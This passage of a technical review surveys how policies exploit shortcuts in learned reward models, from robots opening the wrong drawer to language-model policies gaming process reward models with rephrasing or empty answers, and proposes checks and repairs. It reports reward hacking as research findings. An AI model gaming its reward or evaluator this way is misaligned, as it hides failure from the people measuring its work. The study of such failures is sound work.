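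Event relations didn't work well alone. A reward model trained only on them in this phase satisfied 59% of the relations in held-out failures, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within an average recording, too little to guide a policy. A model trained only on time labels satisfied 42% of the relations, and its predictions varied by 0.593. With both, the figures were 54% and 0.510. Time labels were therefore useful for setting the scale of the predictions, even though they were wrong about setbacks. The combined model still violated nearly half of the relations, so its advantage in policy training came from a partial correction.

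The full system also did well on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with Event2Reward and 37.8% with Robometer. On three other tasks, the averages were 90.0% and 81.7%, respectively. For each task, a person spent about a minute annotating the events in five flawed attempts.

### Features, labels or data?

A network trained on frame order learns its features and its reward from the same signal, so the two are hard to separate, but these comparisons mostly point to the labels and the shortage of failures as the cause. ReWiND uses frozen image features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, so temporal prediction can't have put the time shortcut into those features. The position codes gave the model information about time, and training on the labels encouraged it to use that information. In the Event2Reward experiment, changing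 the labels nearly doubled average success with the same underlying network and starting checkpoint. The researchers optimised policies and measured true success, so this is direct evidence about labels, but the experiment did not test predictive features.

Within each series of robot evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K, the larger version performed much like the smaller one. VLAC-Cut, whose training data include failures and recoveries, had the highest falling F1 of the single-camera robot evaluators, but it detected few cases in which a robot lost something it had already achieved. Failure data may therefore need to cover each kind of setback.

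Pretraining probably contributes too. GVL's vision-language model was not trained on progress labels, but it still gave rising values to ordered frames. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from ordered videos during pretraining to treat chronology as a cue, but they did not test this by changing the pretraining.

There is also evidence that predictive features can improve a reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues used the distance to a goal image as the reward for a planner in a simulated kitchen, and compared VIP with several other encoders of the same architecture. When the planner considered more action sequences, VIP's success rate rose to 44%. The strongest alternatives, a network trained on still images and one trained on the same human videos with a different temporal objective, often did worse with the larger search. VIP's reward was apparently harder to exploit, and the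 comparison suggests that both temporal training and the choice of temporal objective matter. But the experiment had no planted correlate, so it is only indirect evidence about causal confusion.

VIP also depended heavily on its training data. In tests on a real robot, policies that used the encoder trained on human videos succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. Policies that used an encoder trained from scratch on about 20 demonstrations of each task never succeeded, and safety checks stopped the robot on most tasks. The policies used the encoder for both input and reward, so the reward may not have been the only cause of the difference.

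## Do policies exploit the shortcuts in these rewards?

Policies do exploit these shortcuts, and they can do so while their success rates are rising. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues used the simulator's records to see what robots did after training on a frozen reward model. In their main experiment, the policies got better at opening the correct drawer but also opened the wrong one more often.

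### The wrong drawer

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

The robot used a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. This kind of network generates a short series of movements by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. In 512 test attempts, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded, based on eight camera frames. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage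 points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, its published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published recipe rewards the robot for predicted progress until the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. RoboReward-8B is a separate reward model. Wrong-object failures increased in every run that trained on a learned reward. The starting policy, task and training method were the same in every run, so the choice of reward explains the difference from the control runs.

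The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where the simulation-trained policies ran without further training for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and succeeded in 10.8%. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% and succeeded in 17.5%, while the completion policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% and succeeded in 20.0%. Someone who tracked only success would have concluded that Robometer was working and missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

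Elapsed time, the shortcut that RRM-Bench-1K was designed to expose, can't explain these results because every simulated attempt lasted 300 steps and Robometer always received frames from the same eight moments. The shortcut lay in how Robometer handled the object's identity. When the researchers rescored stored attempts with the instruction "open the top drawer", the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 for those that had opened the top drawer. With the instruction "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02. Robometer therefore responded to the kind of task but barely to which drawer the instruction named.

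An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 53.9%, little better than a coin toss. Against all other failures it was 91.4%, and these made up 352 of the 424 failures. The overall figure is the weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

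### Why both outcomes grew

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, so one might expect training to replace the failures with successes. A standard result about reward optimisation shows why it need not. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

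A large $\beta$ means weak optimisation. Slightly raising the probability of one execution $\tau$ gains $r(\tau)$ and costs $\beta(\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + 1)$. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every execution, since otherwise shifting probability from one to another would help. It follows that

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

This is called an exponential tilt. To find the new share of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the tilted probabilities of all its executions. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

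$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its average reward exceeds the average over all executions. It doesn't have to outscore success.

Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for the starting policy's successes, 0.61 for its wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all its attempts. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly its outcome's average and $\beta$ were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while the other failures would fall from 69% to 58%.

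Luo and colleagues repeated this calculation with the actual scores, choosing $\beta$ to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only reweight what the starting policy already did, while fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, which may explain why failures rose more than predicted.

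Under strong optimisation, the executions with the highest scores dominate, and success can fall. The researchers also tested a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion network. In one run trained on Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same policy trained on true completion succeeded 54 times.

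### Predicting and preventing the failure

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so designers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, where the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The average score of decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with that of target stacks, rather than with that of all attempts.

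With the target cube in one position and a nearly red decoy in the other, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks, and it raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. When they swapped the two cubes, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct stacks 0.73. Training on Robometer then eliminated wrong stacks, as predicted. It also eliminated them, as predicted, when the cubes were in their original positions but the decoy was blue in half of the episodes. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in all three cases.

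This suggests an inexpensive check:

1. Run the starting policy once and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score the attempts with the proposed reward model.
3. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check was correct in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On the real robot's videos, Robometer's average was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too. But it covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

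The researchers also found a repair that requires no labels. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position, and rendered the eight frames again for Robometer to score. This edit intervenes on the correlate. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the edited frames show both drawers closed.

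The average score of wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

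Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering needs a simulator during training. It also hides side effects, because a robot that knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer would get the same score as one that didn't. Re-rendering suits tasks where only the named object matters.

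These experiments are direct evidence that policies exploit shortcuts in learned rewards, but only indirect evidence about predictive features, because the researchers did not compare versions of Robometer with and without predictive training. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data and recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object.

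### Rewards inside a world model

In CriticHack, a physics simulator determined what happened and a separate reward model scored it. When a policy trains inside a world model, the same network often does both.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play the video game Minecraft in three phases. First, a transformer learns to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then add a policy head and a reward head and continue training on recordings labelled with tasks and rewards. Finally, the policy plays inside the model. The transformer generates each imagined frame, the reward head scores it, and reinforcement learning updates the policy and a value head that estimates future reward. The transformer and reward head stay fixed during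 this phase, so the reward can't improve as the policy reaches new situations. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it copied from human players.

The design includes two precautions against false predictions by the world model. The reward and policy heads read from task tokens, which can take in information from the rest of the transformer but can't send any back. Without this restriction, the world model could learn that recordings labelled with a mining task tend to contain the mineral, and predict that the mineral will appear regardless of what the player does. Hafner and colleagues call this causal confusion of the world model. They also train the dynamics only on an unselected sample of recordings, because recordings chosen for success would make the world model's predictions too optimistic. Neither precaution stops the reward head from relying on a correlate in the features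 it reads.

After training in imagination, without interacting with the game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of test games and found a diamond in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had done from recordings alone. An agent built on a general vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's policy also performed better after reinforcement learning in imagination than before it. So a reward head on predictive features can guide a policy to better behaviour in the real game. These results measure only the net effect, not how often the imagined rewards were wrong. Some may have been, because many of the tasks reward obtaining an item, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes changed over time.

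A policy trained this way can exploit errors in the dynamics model or the reward head, and shared features make the two more likely to err together. Suppose the latent state records that the gripper has closed around a cup's handle but not whether the grip is firm. If most recorded grasps succeeded, the dynamics model will probably predict that the cup rises and the reward head will predict success.

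This matters if designers use one part to check the other. If a dynamics model and a separate reward model each wrongly accept 10% of failed grasps, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. If the errors all come from the same missing feature, both will accept the same 10%, and their agreement adds no assurance. This is a reason to be cautious about shared encoders, though experiments have not yet measured how large the effect is.

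In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) and its successor *WoVR+* (2026) report that a video world model can generate a convincing but physically impossible success, and that reinforcement learning then favours whatever actions produce it. *VLAW* (2026) traces part of the problem to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. It therefore runs the policy on a real robot and fine-tunes the world model on the resulting successes and failures. World-VLA-Loop also feeds the updated policy's attempts back into its model. The reason, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

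### Can a good enough world model avoid exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that more accurate dynamics alone can't rule out exploitation. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite of their true order. The main theorem states that, for policies that can vary their action probabilities continuously, a pair of dynamics models is always exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

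The proof is based on how a policy's value changes when its action probabilities change slightly. If some small change raises the value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values always rise and fall together, so they rank all policies the same way. The result holds even if only nearly optimal policies are considered.

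The same theorem covers errors in the reward and includes an earlier result about reward hacking as a special case. But it only proves that a misranked pair of policies exists. The difference in their value might be tiny, and training might never reach either one.

The paper therefore also asks when a world model is safe from misrankings larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, meaning that one policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any set of next states. No such misranking can occur if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count, is at most

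$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the reward for completing one task, and the error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends it only to 101. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. For that horizon to be safe, the error would have to stay below about 0.001% in every state. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, so it doesn't strictly apply to Dreamer 4, but it gives an idea of how demanding a guarantee would be. The formula is a worst case, and actual misrankings may be much smaller. The formula also takes the reward as given, so a reward head that relies on a correlate could still mislead a policy within the safe horizon.

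### Adding progress to the true reward

There is a way to use an imperfect progress estimate without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can add the discounted change in any function of the state to the true reward. This is called potential-based reward shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the progress estimate, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

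$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Consider the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps. The estimate $\Phi(s_1)$ enters the first bonus with weight $+\gamma$. It enters the second with weight $-1$, which discounting turns into $-\gamma$, so the two cancel. The same happens to every estimate except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

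If the designers set the estimate to 0 when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy can't influence the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a progress model assigns 0.1 to the start and 0.9 to any open drawer. Opening a drawer earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.71$. When the episode ends at the next step, the bonus is −0.9, or −0.81 after discounting. The bonuses total −0.10 for either drawer. If the true reward at that last step is 1 for the middle drawer, or 0.9 after discounting, and 0 for the upper one, the returns are 0.80 for the middle drawer and −0.10 for the upper one. The progress model's confusion between the drawers doesn't change which one is better to open.

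Shaping can make learning much faster when the estimate is good. *Event2Reward* reports that its method, which uses shaping, raised average success on 40 simulated tasks by 18 points over training with the true reward alone. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad estimate can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from useful states. Even adding a constant to the estimate can affect learning, according to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026). So a policy whose training ends early may still show the effects of a shortcut.

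The guarantee has no value if the progress estimate is the only reward. In the drawer example, opening either drawer or standing still would earn −0.10, so every policy would be optimal. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) defines its reward as the discounted change in estimated progress, with no task reward, and cites the 1999 theorem as a guarantee. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies are the same as those for a reward of zero.

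A policy can still learn from such a reward if the estimate isn't reset to 0 at the end. The total is then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which rewards finishing in a state that looks like success. If the drawer episode ended as soon as a drawer opened, opening either drawer would give a total reward of 0.71. The reward that lets the policy learn therefore also encourages it to exploit the shortcut. ProgAgent reduces this risk by training its reward model to give low, uncertain estimates for the policy's own experience.

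Leaving out the discount factor causes a different problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, consider a reward equal to the plain increase in progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the policy still discounts later rewards, the estimates no longer cancel, and the return becomes

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

A robot rewarded at every step for being in a state with high estimated progress may wait in an almost finished state rather than risk the last move. On three real tasks, average success was 85.0% with potential-based shaping and 41.3% without it, because the robots without shaping reached nearly complete states and stayed there.

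However, Tan and colleagues' full system also takes its completion reward from the progress model, counting the task as done when estimated progress reaches 0.95. Shaping therefore preserves the best policy according to the model's estimate of completion, which might differ from the true task. If the model estimated progress at 0.96 after the robot opened the wrong drawer, the robot would earn the full completion reward. Potential-based shaping prevents exploitation in the long run only when the designers have an independent measure of success. A simulator or a sensor on the drawer can provide one, but many designers use a reward model because they have no such measure.

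### Selecting recordings and training on the score

Designers can also use a reward model to choose which finished recordings to keep, and the reward models in RRM-Bench-1K did this fairly well. A filter that keeps a tenth of the recordings can make any kind of failure at most ten times as common, and it can't create new kinds. People can also look through the recordings it keeps.

Even so, choosing only the highest-scoring attempts can be risky. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 drawer attempts from a second starting policy and policies trained from it. Of these, 30% were successes, 17% were wrong-object failures and the rest were other failures. Of the 256 that Robometer scored highest, 39% were successes and the other 61% were all wrong-object failures, the kind that looked most like success. Thirteen of the top 16 were wrong-object failures.

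A single round of moderate filtering may work if most bad recordings score low. Training on the score requires much greater accuracy, because every update produces new attempts for the same reward model to score, and small ranking errors accumulate. In another set of drawer attempts, Robometer assigned a success probability above 0.6 to 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. Suppose a policy starts with the success and failure rates of the first drawer experiment, and in each round learns to reproduce exactly the attempts that pass this threshold. If the pass rates stay the same, success rises from 17% to 48% after one round, and wrong-object failures also reach 48%. After ten rounds, the robot succeeds about 15% of the time and opens the wrong drawer about 85% of the time.

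## Do language reward models inherit shortcuts from next-token prediction?

Language models allow a more controlled test of inheritance than robots do, because researchers can train two reward models on the same human preferences and change only the pretrained network they start from. These experiments show that reward models inherit both preferences and errors from pretraining. But continuing to train a reward model on text prediction can make it harder to exploit.

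### From the next token to a score

After each token of a text, a language model computes a hidden state $h_t$, from which its final layer, the language head $W$, predicts the next token. A language reward model, as described earlier, has a scalar head $w$ in its place, which turns the hidden state after the last token $T$ of an answer into a reward:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad r = w^\top h_T$$

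Pretraining shaped the hidden states to predict later text. Representing what a proof has established so far helps predict its next line. So does representing the writer's vocabulary, confidence and formatting, because these tend to carry over from one line to the next. A language model has less freedom to discard information than the JEPAs described earlier, because its targets are actual tokens and not codes that it can simplify. The main concern is therefore that the hidden state makes features such as tone easy for a reward head to use, whether or not they matter to quality.

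### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

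The team also trained its own Gemma and Llama reward models with the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap between Gemma and Llama, but did not close the gap between either family and a third one, Qwen.

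The same pattern was present in the language models' next-token probabilities before any reward training. To measure it, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the same tilt rule that predicted the drawer failures. If a word has probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 would score $0.175 \times \ln 6$, or about 0.31. The first factor stops words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

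This is strong evidence of inheritance, but not of causal confusion. The prompts have no right answer, so a preference for "Love" is not a mistake. The researchers also didn't train policies on these rewards to see how the policies would behave.

### Shared pretraining and shared errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined reward model errors using models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five networks of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of web text they saw. The researchers then trained five reward models from each network, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

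The reward models disagreed more once a policy was optimised. In one test, a reward model picked the best of several answers, and other reward models scored its choice. Models that shared its pretraining scored the chosen answers higher than models that didn't. This suggests that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers.

That matters for ensembles, which average several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. If each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

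$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only cuts it to 84%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 80%.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models on a summarisation task, where a larger reward model judged the chosen summaries against those of the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. With a separate language model as judge, the advantage of separate pretraining held on this task, but the ensembles did not differ significantly on a dialogue task.

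These networks learned to fill in missing stretches of text, not to predict the next token, so the experiment is evidence about shared pretraining in general. It is still relevant to current designs because, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes, some designers save money by building an ensemble from one shared network with several linear heads. Such an ensemble would have little protection against errors in the shared features.

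### Pretraining or preference data?

Even ensembles with separate pretraining did not stop policies from exploiting some features. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. In the summarisation task, where the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, summaries doubled in length.

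The length and list shortcuts may have different origins. The preference data linked length to quality, and optimisation amplified that link. The data contained no overall link between lists and quality, so the reward models' bias towards lists could have come from pretraining. But lists might also correlate with some other feature that people preferred, or the reward models might extrapolate badly to answers unlike those in the data.

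A better test would combine several pretrained networks with several preference datasets. Changing only the network would show whether pretraining contributes to a bias, and changing only the dataset would show whether the preference data do. Christian and colleagues did a small version of this and found that the choice of network affected the ranking of agency and communion words, while switching datasets made little difference. Their saved copies from different points in training can also help separate the two sources, because an inherited bias is present from the start and may fade, whereas a bias learned from preferences should grow.

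Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, attribute reward models' bias towards long answers and agreement with the user to preference data. If people mostly chose answers that agreed with the user, a reward model can predict most of their choices from agreement alone. Researchers could test this explanation by rebalancing the comparisons so that the preferred answer is the one that agrees more with the user exactly half the time, including among answers of similar quality. If a reward model trained on the rebalanced data still favoured agreement, pretraining would be a likely source.

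The two sources can also work together, since preference data may supply the correlation with length while pretraining determines how easily the reward head can read length from the hidden state. Comparisons between pretrained networks can't reveal a bias that all of them share. Eisenstein and colleagues' networks all learned from the same collection of web text with the same objective. Neither they nor Christian and colleagues changed the objective while keeping the text the same, so neither experiment can show whether a bias comes from prediction itself or from what people write on the web.

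### Keeping the text-prediction loss

Training a new reward head can damage useful pretrained features, because the head starts with random weights and its early errors change the network underneath. To prevent this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language head and trained it alongside the reward head:

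$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}$$

Both heads take the same hidden states as input. In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the language head assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer.

The table shows the percentage of human preferences that different reward models predicted correctly. All used the same 2-billion-parameter language model and 400,000 comparisons. The last two columns are for preference datasets that differ from the training data.

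| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text-prediction loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data. With only 40,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 78.7%. The model with frozen pretrained features did worst, so the features have to adapt to preferences, but apparently not too much.

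Yang and colleagues also tested how easily their reward models could be exploited. A separate reward model served as the true reward and labelled 20,000 comparisons. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on these labels and used them to select the best of up to 405 answers. The true score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. In reinforcement learning with standard reward models, the policies' true score started to fall early while the learned reward kept rising, whereas both rose with the text loss. The advantage remained when they reversed 25% of the labels.

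This is close to the direct test of predictive features described at the start. But the researchers didn't plant a correlate, so the results don't show whether the text loss made the reward model rely less on shortcuts or helped it learn more from limited data. The loss also applies only to preferred answers, so it teaches the model preferences as well as text prediction.

The choice of true reward may have helped too. The labelling model was built on Mistral 7B, as was the larger of the two reward models that Yang and colleagues tested. Staying close to Mistral's features could make it easier to imitate the labelling model, an advantage that would not exist with human judges. The text loss did help more with Mistral than with Gemma.

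Christian and colleagues examined public Gemma and Llama reward models trained with this method and found a large gap between agency and communion even after more than 630,000 comparisons. This suggests a possible drawback: the text loss may preserve inherited values along with features that generalise well. They caution that establishing this would take more targeted experiments.

### Process reward models predict success

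A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps automatically when the final answer is known. A language model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from the end of step $t$. If $K_t$ of these attempts reach the right answer, the step's label is

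$$\hat q_t = \frac{K_t}{N} \quad \text{(soft)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } K_t = 0 \end{cases} \quad \text{(hard)}$$

A reward head on a language model then learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far.

In one respect, these labels are better than the time labels used for robots, because they estimate an interventional probability and not just a correlation in old recordings. The completer sees only the text and continues from it, so the estimate measures what happens when someone sets the partial solution to that text and lets the completer finish.

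A step's soft label is the share of attempts in which a completer reaches the right answer from that step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution contains the line "12 × 15 = 170". A good completer may correct the mistake and reach the right answer in six of eight attempts, giving the wrong step a label of 0.75. On a very hard problem, the completer may fail all eight attempts after a correct step, giving that step a label of 0. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors in such labels mainly to these limits of the completer.

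Hard labels are especially likely to count a wrong step as correct, because one successful attempt is enough. If a completer recovers from a mistake only 10% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Soft labels are noisy, since eight attempts with a true success rate of 50% give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count of successes out of $N$, not as an exact probability. This accounts for the noise, but even an infinite number of attempts would measure the completer's chance of success, not whether the step is correct.

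In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three kinds of step labels. They tested how well each model picked the best of eight solutions and whether it located the first error in a solution. The score for the second test, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Accuracy when picking from eight | Error location (F1) |
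|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The success predictor was slightly better at picking answers and much worse at finding mistakes. Its error-location score fell from 74.0 on primary-school problems to 19.8 on the hardest olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the predictor as closer to a value model, which estimates future success, than to a check on the current step. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses separate labels for a step's correctness and for the chance of eventual success.

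### Training policies on process rewards

In 2023, reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's process rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on primary-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on a harder set. But more recent studies have found that policies can also learn to exploit process rewards.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. One reward came from Skywork, a process reward model that estimates the probability of success. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

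To find out what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's rephrased solutions. So 0.169 of the 0.395 increase, or 43%, depended on wording. Because rephrasing is an intervention on a correlate, the drop shows that wording affected the score. The rest of the increase remained after rephrasing, but it did not come with many right answers either.

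A test on ordinary solutions could easily have missed this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions from an existing benchmark, the score of a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. The models differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model's scores can seem unaffected by style until a policy searches for a style that raises them.

Such failures can have causes other than predicting success. The researchers also used a Qwen reward model designed to locate the first error, and took the lowest step score as the reward. The policy soon earned a perfect reward by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake but doesn't solve anything. The AIME problems were also far too hard for the small policy, which probably made it easier to learn empty or impressive-sounding answers than correct ones.

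How designers combine step scores also affects what the policy learns. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human judgements of each step. When the return was the sum of the step rewards, the policy learned to produce introductory thinking without attempting a solution, because every harmless step added to the total. Using the lowest step reward instead removed that incentive and made training much more stable. This method doesn't rule out empty answers, as the Qwen result shows, and Cheng and colleagues also saw policies collapse to one step or none. Their best model also received a reward for the correct final answer on 10% of the problems.

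Other studies report exploitation of the same kind:

- *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that appended an already solved problem to a failed attempt, split solutions into more steps or compressed them into one, depending on how the reward was calculated.
- *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process reward models with edits that should not have changed the scores. Two models were most sensitive to the position of steps and two to added steps.
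- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent often gathered evidence without finishing the job. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem.

There is also evidence that next-token probabilities can provide a more robust reward than human labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, placed a plus or minus sign after each step and recorded the probability that a language model gave to each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

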